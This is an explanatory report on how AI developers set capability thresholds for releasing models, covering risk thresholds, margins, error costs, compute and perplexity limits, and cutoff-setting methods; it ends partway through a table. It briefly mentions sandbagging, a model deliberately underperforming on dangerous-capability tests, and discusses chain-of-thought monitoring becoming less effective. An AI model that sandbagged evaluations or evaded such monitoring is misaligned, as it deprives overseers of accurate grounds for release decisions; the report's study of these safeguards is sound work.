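# Capability thresholds for AI deployment: choosing a cutoff, setting its margin, and deciding when a model comes close

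## How a capability threshold decides a release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a new model, and often while they are still training it. Unlike a high score on an ordinary benchmark, a high score on one of these tests can oblige the developer to add protections or withhold the model.

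A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, described in words, at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour, such as filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and security that keeps thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the published safety policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among their common elements.

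A developer that finds its model below every threshold can release it by arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A structured case for this claim is called an inability argument. If the model is at or above a threshold, the developer may release it with safeguards, perhaps only to selected customers, or hold it back until the safeguards are ready.

### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

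Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2023. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems trusted widely enough that they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

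OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development as well. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

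Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Version 3.1 (April 2026), the newest listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

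When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI and Google do not release it until they judge the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of the risk. It promises to delay only in a few situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

### From a harm to a decision

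The reasoning in all three frameworks starts with a harm to prevent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, sets the bar much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

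Frameworks usually go wrong at this step by leaving out a harm. Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it describes as exploratory, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none. OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for cyberattacks, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy doesn't include one. If no threshold covers a harm, this mechanism can't hold up a release because of it, however capable the model is. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if testers can measure it, among other criteria, so which harms get a threshold depends partly on what current tests can measure.

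Nobody can bring the chance of such a harm to zero, so the developer has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Google refers to "an acceptable level" of risk, and OpenAI to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. Neither company's phrase specifies a probability, and whether developers should state one, as a risk threshold, is disputed. Without a number, an outsider can hardly check that the capability threshold is in the right place, and a company can become more tolerant of risk without changing the wording of its policy. Competitors' models also affect the judgement. Google considers whether a similarly capable model with weaker protections is already public, because releasing its own model would then add less risk.

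Next, the developer describes a capability that would push the risk above the tolerable level. Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to follow them. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If the baseline were whatever is on the market today, the threshold would rise each time a competitor released a stronger model.

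Wording of this kind can miss a path to harm that nobody foresaw. Two careful people could also disagree about whether the same model's help was "meaningful". Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Testers use substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work, simulated networks to break into, and programming tasks with a known solution, because developers can't give a model to novices and wait to see whether anyone builds a weapon. The cutoff is the test score that the developer uses to represent the capability threshold. OpenAI describes these tests as proxies and sets performance levels in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold.

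A proxy can mislead in either direction. Models will pass the cutoff well before they are dangerous if the tasks are easier than the real undertaking, and a dangerous model may score low if the tasks are too narrow to include what it does well. Anthropic gave both reasons when it stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024. OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. A model that fails written questions about laboratory procedure probably cannot coach a novice through the procedure, but one that answers them all correctly may still be a poor coach because much of laboratory skill is not written down.

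The testers then run the model, and its score depends heavily on how they run it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. Google tries to give its models suitable scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and extra computing time during the test, because others may later put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own testers did. Under-elicitation occurs when better elicitation would have produced a higher score. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

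Chance also affects the score, since the same model may do better or worse on a second run of the same tasks. A model may perform below its ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. Most faults in testing lower the score, but a model whose training data included the questions can score too high.

People make the final decision about whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most releases. Google assigns the judgement to an "appropriate governance function" within the company. The score is only part of what these people consider. OpenAI says it makes a holistic judgement that also draws on attacks staged by human experts,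 outside consultations and tests by third parties.

That latitude is useful when a test turns out to be faulty. It also leaves room for wishful thinking, because most of the people who weigh the evidence work for the company that would profit from the release. Judgement can also favour caution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then unreleased model. By September, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

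Developers also make the decision more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, for use by the company's own staff and for release to the public. Google may let a small number of trusted testers use a model before completing the full assessment, if it judges the risk of this limited release acceptable.

### Two possible errors and a score of 44

To illustrate the last steps, suppose a developer has a capability threshold for models that can automate break-ins to computer networks. It tests models on 100 tasks, each scored as solved or failed, and has set the cutoff at 50% solved. Its new model solves 44% and has none of the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require.

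The gap is the distance between a model's measured score and the cutoff, here six percentage points. The margin is the gap that the developer requires before it treats a model as below the threshold. This model's score of 44% is low enough if the margin is zero, but not if the margin is ten points, which would require a score of 40% or less. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* expressed a margin in words. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

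With any margin, the developer can make two kinds of error. False clearance means treating a model as below the threshold when it has reached or passed it. A false alarm means treating a model as having reached the threshold when it hasn't. For a given test, a wider margin makes false clearance rarer and false alarms more common.

After a false clearance, the developer releases the model without the safeguards its capabilities require. The victims of an attack suffer most of the harm, and many of them will never have used the model or had any say in its release. The developer may face lawsuits and lose its reputation, but those losses could be small compared with the damage. Some false clearances also can't be reversed, because once the weights are public or stolen, whoever holds them can remove protections built into the model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

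A false alarm wastes the developer's staff time and computing, and loses it sales to a competitor. It also harms users. A filter meant to stop weapon-makers may block a vaccine researcher, and a restriction on hacking tools may keep them from the people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks. These losses are smaller than a catastrophe but much more certain, and they recur with each needless restriction. However, the developer can usually undo the mistake. The earlier Anthropic policy provided for a second assessment, alongside the move to stronger safeguards, to check whether still more were necessary. Similar testing could show that an alarm was false.

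Anthropic argues in its current policy that too much caution can also harm the public. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic has a commercial reason not to pause, and the strength of its argument depends on what competitors would actually do. Still, it is a reason to count possible harm to the public, and not only the developer's losses, among the effects of a false alarm.

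A simple calculation shows how unequal costs affect the decision. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model is at or above the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of a false clearance and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as below the threshold has an expected cost of *p* × *C*, and treating it as above has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. The first is smaller only when

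*p* < *A* / (*A* + *C*).

If a false clearance would do society 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should clear the model only if *p* is below 1%. But suppose the developer would bear all of the loss from a false alarm and only one eleventh of the loss from a false clearance. If it counts only its own losses, the ratio falls from 99 to 9, and the same formula permits clearance at any probability below 10%. These ratios are made up, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. But the direction of the effect does not depend on them, so a company that sets its own margin has a reason to set it narrower than the public would want.

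The model that solved 44% of the tasks scored below the 50% cutoff. Under Google's rule, a model that reaches none of the capability levels poses an acceptable risk, so the developer could release this one without the stronger safeguards if the score reflected its full capability. But 44% is what one team got out of the model on one set of tasks. Whether a six-point gap is enough depends on how much the score would change on a second run, how much more a determined attacker could get out of the model, and how much more capable it might become after release.

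## Choosing the level of capability that triggers action

Somebody had to set the capability threshold in that example before anyone could choose the tasks or a cutoff for them. Developers have mostly set such thresholds without quantifying the risk they would tolerate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that developers begin by stating how much risk is too much.

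### Starting from a tolerable risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a developer might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Operators whose risk lies between two such limits typically have to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

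To apply the idea to AI, a regulator or developer first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer then bases its decisions mainly on tests for the capability. Koessler and colleagues would let direct estimates of risk inform those decisions but not determine them.

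They give several reasons for taking the longer route. A capability is only a proxy for harm, since the damage also depends on how many malicious people can use the model and how well society can defend itself. If a company asks only whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and not how likely that is, it may set its threshold needlessly low. Stating risk in deaths or dollars lets a developer compare dangers. Without a common unit, it could tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to convince itself that whatever risk its finished model poses is acceptable.

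The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Aircraft engineers have long records of how often parts fail, but there is no comparable record of people attempting mass murder with the help of AI. A general-purpose model could also be used to cause harm in more ways than analysts can list. And a company that must stay under a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and give risk estimates more weight if the estimates improve. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the risk limit, because doing so involves weighing harms to the public against benefits and costs.

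### A worked example

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 people have access to a new model and a motive to attempt a biological attack, and that 1% of them, or ten people, try each year. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds without the model, and three in 1,000 succeed with it. Each successful attack kills 10,000 people.

The extra deaths to expect each year are

*N* × *a* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *H*,

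where *N* is the number of potential attackers, *a* the chance that each makes an attempt, *s*₀ and *s*₁ the chances of success without and with the model, and *H* the number of deaths per successful attack. Here that is 1,000 × 0.01 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 10,000, or 200 deaths a year.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate an increase of 100 expected deaths a year. Dividing 100 by the ten attempts a year and the 10,000 deaths per successful attack gives a tolerable increase of 0.1 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. The capability threshold is the level at which a model raises that chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. The new model raises it to 0.3%, so it exceeds the threshold.

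The answer depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows well. The table keeps every other input the same.

| Attempts a year | Expected deaths a year without the model | Highest tolerable chance of success with the model | A model that raises the chance to 0.3% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.6% | below the threshold |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2% | above the threshold |
| 50 | 500 | 0.12% | above the threshold |

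With two attempts a year, a model can multiply the chance of success by 6 before it reaches the limit, but with fifty attempts, by only 1.2. Analysts who agree on everything about the model, and on how much risk to tolerate, could still disagree about whether to release it if they expect different numbers of attempts.

The number of attempts may also depend on the model. People who would once have given up might try if they expected competent help. If attempts rose from ten to fifteen a year, the new model would add 350 expected deaths instead of 200, even though its effect on each attempt was the same.

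Measuring the chance of success directly before each release would be impractical, even if it were ethical. A trial that could distinguish a 0.1% chance of success from a 0.2% chance would need roughly 23,500 novices in each of its two groups, by the usual statistical standards of 5% significance and 80% power.

Expected deaths also don't show whether people would die in rare, large disasters or frequent, small ones. In the example with ten attempts a year, the model raises the number of successful attacks from one a century to three, so in most years nobody would die with or without it. A society may fear one attack that kills 10,000 people more than 10,000 accidents that each kill one person. To account for this, regulators in other industries often set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, with lower maximums for larger disasters.

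### Total and marginal risk

In the example, the total risk with the new model available is 300 expected deaths a year from the ten attempts. The marginal risk is the increase over a baseline, here the 200 deaths that would not be expected without the model. The other 100 would be expected anyway, so a limit of 100 on total risk would already be reached before the model existed, and the developer would have to withhold even a model that gave no help with the attempts. It therefore makes sense to hold a developer responsible for the increase, but its size depends on the baseline chosen.

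A model's added risk can be measured against what a person could do with a web search or with a competitor's model. Suppose a rival has already released a model that raises the chance of success to 0.3%. A second model of equal ability adds 200 expected deaths compared with web search, but none compared with the rival's model. The second figure is the relevant one for judging what releasing the second model would change. Withholding that model protects nobody while attackers can use the first, which is why Google takes competitors' models into account.

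However, measuring a model's added risk against rival models lets the tolerated risk grow with each release. If four companies release models in turn, and each model raises the chance of success by 0.08 percentage points over the best one already on the market, then each release adds 80 expected deaths a year, which is within the limit of 100. Together, though, they raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.42% and add 320 expected deaths a year. Also, once two companies have released equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that removing its own would make no difference, while the public bears the whole increase in risk.

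OpenAI's framework avoids this drift by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. Measured against a fixed baseline, the second of those four releases would already have exceeded the limit, with an increase of 160. However, a fixed baseline may require a developer to restrict help that anyone can get elsewhere, and this problem grows as the fixed year recedes. Testers also find the baseline harder to reproduce over time. Even web search has changed, since search engines now answer questions with AI and the web contains a lot of AI-written text. A fixed year is still the better choice for a threshold meant to limit how much danger accumulates. The market baseline measures only what one release adds to the tools already available, so a developer that uses it should also track the total increase across releases.

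### Biology and help for non-experts

The leading companies have used similar wording for biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices making a known threat. Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The first version of Google's framework, also from 2024, referred to non-experts developing known biological threats.

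The calculation suggests this is because few people are expert virologists, and those few can already do much of the work without a model. Suppose an expert makes one attempt a decade and the model raises the chance of success from 5% to 6%. That adds 0.001 successful attacks a year. The ten yearly attempts by novices in the earlier example add 0.02, twenty times as many. Far more people have some scientific training, and if lack of skill now stops most of them, a model that supplies the skill removes the main obstacle.

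Known threats are also easier to test for, because testers can check a model's advice about a documented agent against what specialists already know. They can't do this for a pathogen that doesn't exist. The case for concentrating on novices is weaker if a model could help an expert create something worse than any known agent, because the harm from a single success might outweigh the small number of people able to attempt it. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate thresholds for novel threats.

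The wording leaves several terms vague. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningful" help. The rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in the worked example could count as meaningful because it doubles the chance of success, or as trivial because 998 novices in 1,000 would still fail. A "novice" could be a graduate who has spent a year in a laboratory or one who has only attended lectures. The first has practical skills that the second lacks, so the same advice might be enough for one and useless to the other. It is also unclear whether a person has created a threat once they obtain a sample of a pathogen, or only once they produce enough of it to cause an epidemic or a mass poisoning.

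Known biological threats differ enormously in how many people they could kill. If an agent would kill ten people per attack, a model could make all ten yearly attempts succeed without exceeding the limit of 100 extra deaths a year. If an agent would kill a million people per attack, raising the chance of success by 0.001 percentage points would reach the same limit. A threshold that covers both as "known" biological threats therefore doesn't correspond to a single level of risk. Developers can narrow the range by naming the agents and stages they have in mind, but they have to keep part of that list secret because it would also help attackers.

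### What experts said they wanted

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports what experts think a good threshold would look like. In autumn 2024, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford invited 379 experts in AI research and policy, and 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements, though not everyone rated every statement.

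Participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different thresholds for different purposes. For example, one might trigger closer scrutiny and another decide whether a developer may deploy a system. They also wanted thresholds to be justified, allow for uncertainty and remain useful as the technology changes, with outsiders able to verify them and governments able to enforce them. Most participants wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold. Existing capability thresholds only partly meet these wishes, because companies write their own and judge whether their models have reached them.

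Schuett and colleagues found support for the general idea of using several thresholds, but no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold, how many levels there should be, or what a company should do after crossing one, beyond reporting it. The result gives a developer little help in placing a threshold. It may also overstate enthusiasm for thresholds, because the questionnaire had no direct question about whether they were a suitable tool, and some participants volunteered doubts.

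The experts were divided on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Many liked that it is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it, while others objected that developers could game it and that it might soon become ineffective. But they widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

### Training compute

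The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion, but these duties do not forbid releasing it.

Regulators can apply a compute threshold early, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use. A capability threshold can't be applied until there is a model to test. But Koessler and colleagues point out that compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer testing.

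The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. If, for example, better training methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model trained today with 2 × 10^25 operations would be over the European line, but an equally capable model trained three years later would need only 2.5 × 10^24 and fall well below it. A regulator could lower the line each year, but would then also catch many harmless models. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more time to work through each question, and the training total doesn't include that compute.

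### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different quantity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers give the model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually followed. The log-perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

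−(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*),

where *p*₁ to *pₙ* are those probabilities. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, which are the usual convention, a score of 0.69 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 50% on (geometric) average.

OpenAI tested the models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores are for base models, which have completed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but not the later stages that turn them into useful assistants. The 0.76 figure below comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the average probabilities are calculated from the scores.

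| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further new abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

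Pachocki argues that surprising capabilities emerge mainly from progress on this score, and that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects this kind of monitoring to become less effective as models improve. He also warns that, as soon as 2027, AI could speed up pretraining research so much that work on monitoring can't keep up.

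A limit on perplexity would halt development at an agreed point whatever the new ability turned out to be, so it would cover dangers for which nobody has written a capability threshold. But the limit isn't linked to a particular harm. Developers can't tell from a score of 0.69 how many attackers a model would help, so they can't use the score in a calculation like the one above.

Pachocki acknowledged this weakness, along with three others that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different test and training data. Perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its score. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is inherently unpredictable. Close to that floor, small improvements in the score would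 correspond to large gains in ability. For example, if the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.6, the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

Differences in how models split text into tokens make developers even harder to compare. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their score per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 104, the one that splits it into 130 tokens scores 0.80. The one that splits it into 160 tokens scores 0.65 and appears to have passed the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing the error by the number of characters instead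 would correct this. Developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to competitors.

Progress outside pretraining is the more serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress then came from later stages of training and the shift to step-by-step reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The score has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now. But a developer that reached it could go back to improving its models by other means.

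Part of the graph's shape may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how its models split text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could also game the score. A company, they say, could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would understate its abilities. Even so, they consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They think the proposal would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development, and would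 accept it as one component among several. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports further objections from competitors. Microsoft's AI chief said scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove a model accurate. The point about accuracy is correct but only slightly weakens the proposal, because Pachocki wants to use the score to anticipate new abilities, and a model can be dangerous without being reliably truthful. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named an alternative metric.

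*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is his forecast of where new abilities will appear. On 30 November, OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to meet criteria focused on how well people can monitor the models before going beyond the first threshold, but the statement does not give a number for that threshold either.

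## Turning the threshold into a score on a test

When a capability threshold is stated in words, testers have to decide which test scores should count as dangerous. They list the abilities that the threat requires, choose tasks that represent those abilities, and find out how people with and without the abilities score on them. They then set the cutoff somewhere between the two groups' scores.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

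*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through the early steps with an example from cybersecurity. An official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system worries that software developers at critical infrastructure, such as a power station, could use it to attack their employer. These developers can already program and know the site, so help with either would add little danger. The ability that matters is lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to the others. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at a system whose code moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Testers would run the code against the security products that such sites use.

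If the official feared outsiders instead, the list would also include finding a way in. The choice of threat therefore determines which tasks belong in the test. OpenAI's biology tests, for instance, rest on the hypothesis that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things stopping novices from making a known weapon. The company puts particular weight on tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so its testers ask models about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. If the real obstacle is something else, such as getting hold of materials, a high score on these questions is weak evidence of danger.

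Once the tasks exist, suppose testers give them to 20 people who have done this kind of work and 20 who haven't. With a cutoff of 50%, two of the skilled people fall below it and three of the unskilled people reach it. Lowering the cutoff to 40% leaves no skilled person below it, but six unskilled people reach it. If clearing a dangerous model would do much more harm than flagging a safe one, 40% is the better choice. Educational testers call this the contrasting-groups method. It is less reliable for AI because skilled people also have abilities the test doesn't measure, such as steady hands and the ability to spot a contaminated sample, and a model trained on textbooks could match their scores without those abilities.

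### Comparing the model with experts

OpenAI sets most of its biology cutoffs using only skilled people. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested Astra, gives the cutoffs and scores for the four tests of its High threshold. Because Astra refuses to answer some questions, OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Basis of the cutoff | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
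|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, on published procedures (108) | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | most common expert answer | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished procedures (156) | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

For three of the tests, the cutoff is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which is demanding because about four in five experts don't exceed it. The virologists averaged 22.1%, so a model that scored 26% would outperform the average virologist and still be below the cutoff. The groups are also small. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, and a different dozen could easily have moved it by several points. For the 80% cutoff, OpenAI took the experts' most common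 answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them all. A group's most common answers usually score higher than its typical member's, so this cutoff is harder to reach than an average expert's score.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practices among leading developers, using experts as the standard assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as capabilities approach expert level. That assumption may be wrong for novices who can try repeatedly or who need help with only one step.

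The comparison also depends on giving people and models similar conditions. One test of *Mythos 5.1*, a Claude model that Anthropic released in September 2026, involved designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. A LessWrong post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If that is right, a cutoff based on the people's scores is too high for a model with so few resources by comparison.

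### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can link a model's test score to how much the model helps novices. Researchers give some novices access to a model and others only ordinary resources, then have both groups attempt a harmless version of the dangerous work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using the results to set cutoffs on cheaper tests.

Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory exercise without a model. Three other groups each get help from a different model, and the models score 30%, 45% and 60% on a written test. The completion rates in these groups are 11%, 14% and 24%, respectively. If the developer regards doubling the completion rate as meaningful help, the cutoff is the test score at which the rate would reach 20%. Drawing a straight line between the results for the two stronger models gives a cutoff of 54%.

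The trial would need about 200 novices in each group to distinguish a completion rate of 10% from one of 20%, by the same statistical standards that required 23,500 for a real attack. Distinguishing 10% from 14% would take about 1,000 per group. Smaller trials can show that a model helps a great deal, but can't establish precisely where help becomes meaningful. The exercise is still a substitute for a real attack, since participants don't have to obtain a pathogen or avoid the police.

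Without such trials, the link between written tests and danger is largely an assumption. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that models did increasingly well on biology benchmarks, but that it remained unclear whether they helped novices do better than they would with the internet alone (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). OpenAI concedes that further laboratory trials may overturn its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

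### Expert judgement and the Angoff method

Trials are too slow or expensive to run for every model, so when a test has no useful human baseline, developers ask specialists what score would be worrying. Educational testers have a structured way of doing this, the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Each judge's cutoff is the average of their estimates, and the panel's cutoff is the average across judges.

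For a capability threshold, the borderline candidate would be a model just capable enough to reach it. In this example with invented numbers, three judges estimate such a model's chance of solving each of five hacking tasks.

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
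| 5 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Judge's cutoff | 56% | 44% | 65% | 55% |

The panel's cutoff is 55%. A model that solved 44% of a large set of such tasks would be eleven points below that cutoff but exactly at judge B's.

Disagreement on this scale is not unusual. In professional examinations, judges' individual cutoffs commonly differ by ten percentage points or more, although the spread depends on the panel and the test. Examiners often let judges discuss their estimates, show them how real candidates did, and have them rate the questions again, which tends to bring the estimates closer together. With the spread in the table, increasing the panel from three judges to twelve reduces the standard error of its average from about six points to three. Adding judges does not correct an error they all share, such as underestimating what a borderline model can do.

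Judging a borderline model is harder than judging a borderline student. Examiners have usually taught students who barely passed, but nobody has worked with a model known to be only just dangerous enough to cross the threshold. Models also fail easy tasks and solve hard ones in combinations that are rare in people, so estimates of how a borderline model would do on each task are less reliable. Judges can instead imagine the least skilled person who could coach a novice through the work. Such a person is more familiar to them, but they still have to assume that a model with the same score would be equally helpful.

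For three of Astra's tests for the Critical biology threshold, OpenAI set provisional cutoffs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The Angoff method doesn't fit these tests well because testers score them on the overall accuracy of a set of predictions, so there are no separate questions for a judge to rate. OpenAI says that setting the cutoffs was difficult but doesn't report how much the experts disagreed.

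### Reading a level from graded tasks

An average score can hide which tasks a model solved. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), the security company where Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper, sorts tasks by difficulty instead. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes the method. Testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, then run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty level as a curve. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

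Suppose two models attempt equal numbers of tasks at five levels, with these invented results.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 80% | 45% | 12% | 0% | 46.4% |
| Model Y | 60% | 55% | 50% | 40% | 27% | 46.4% |

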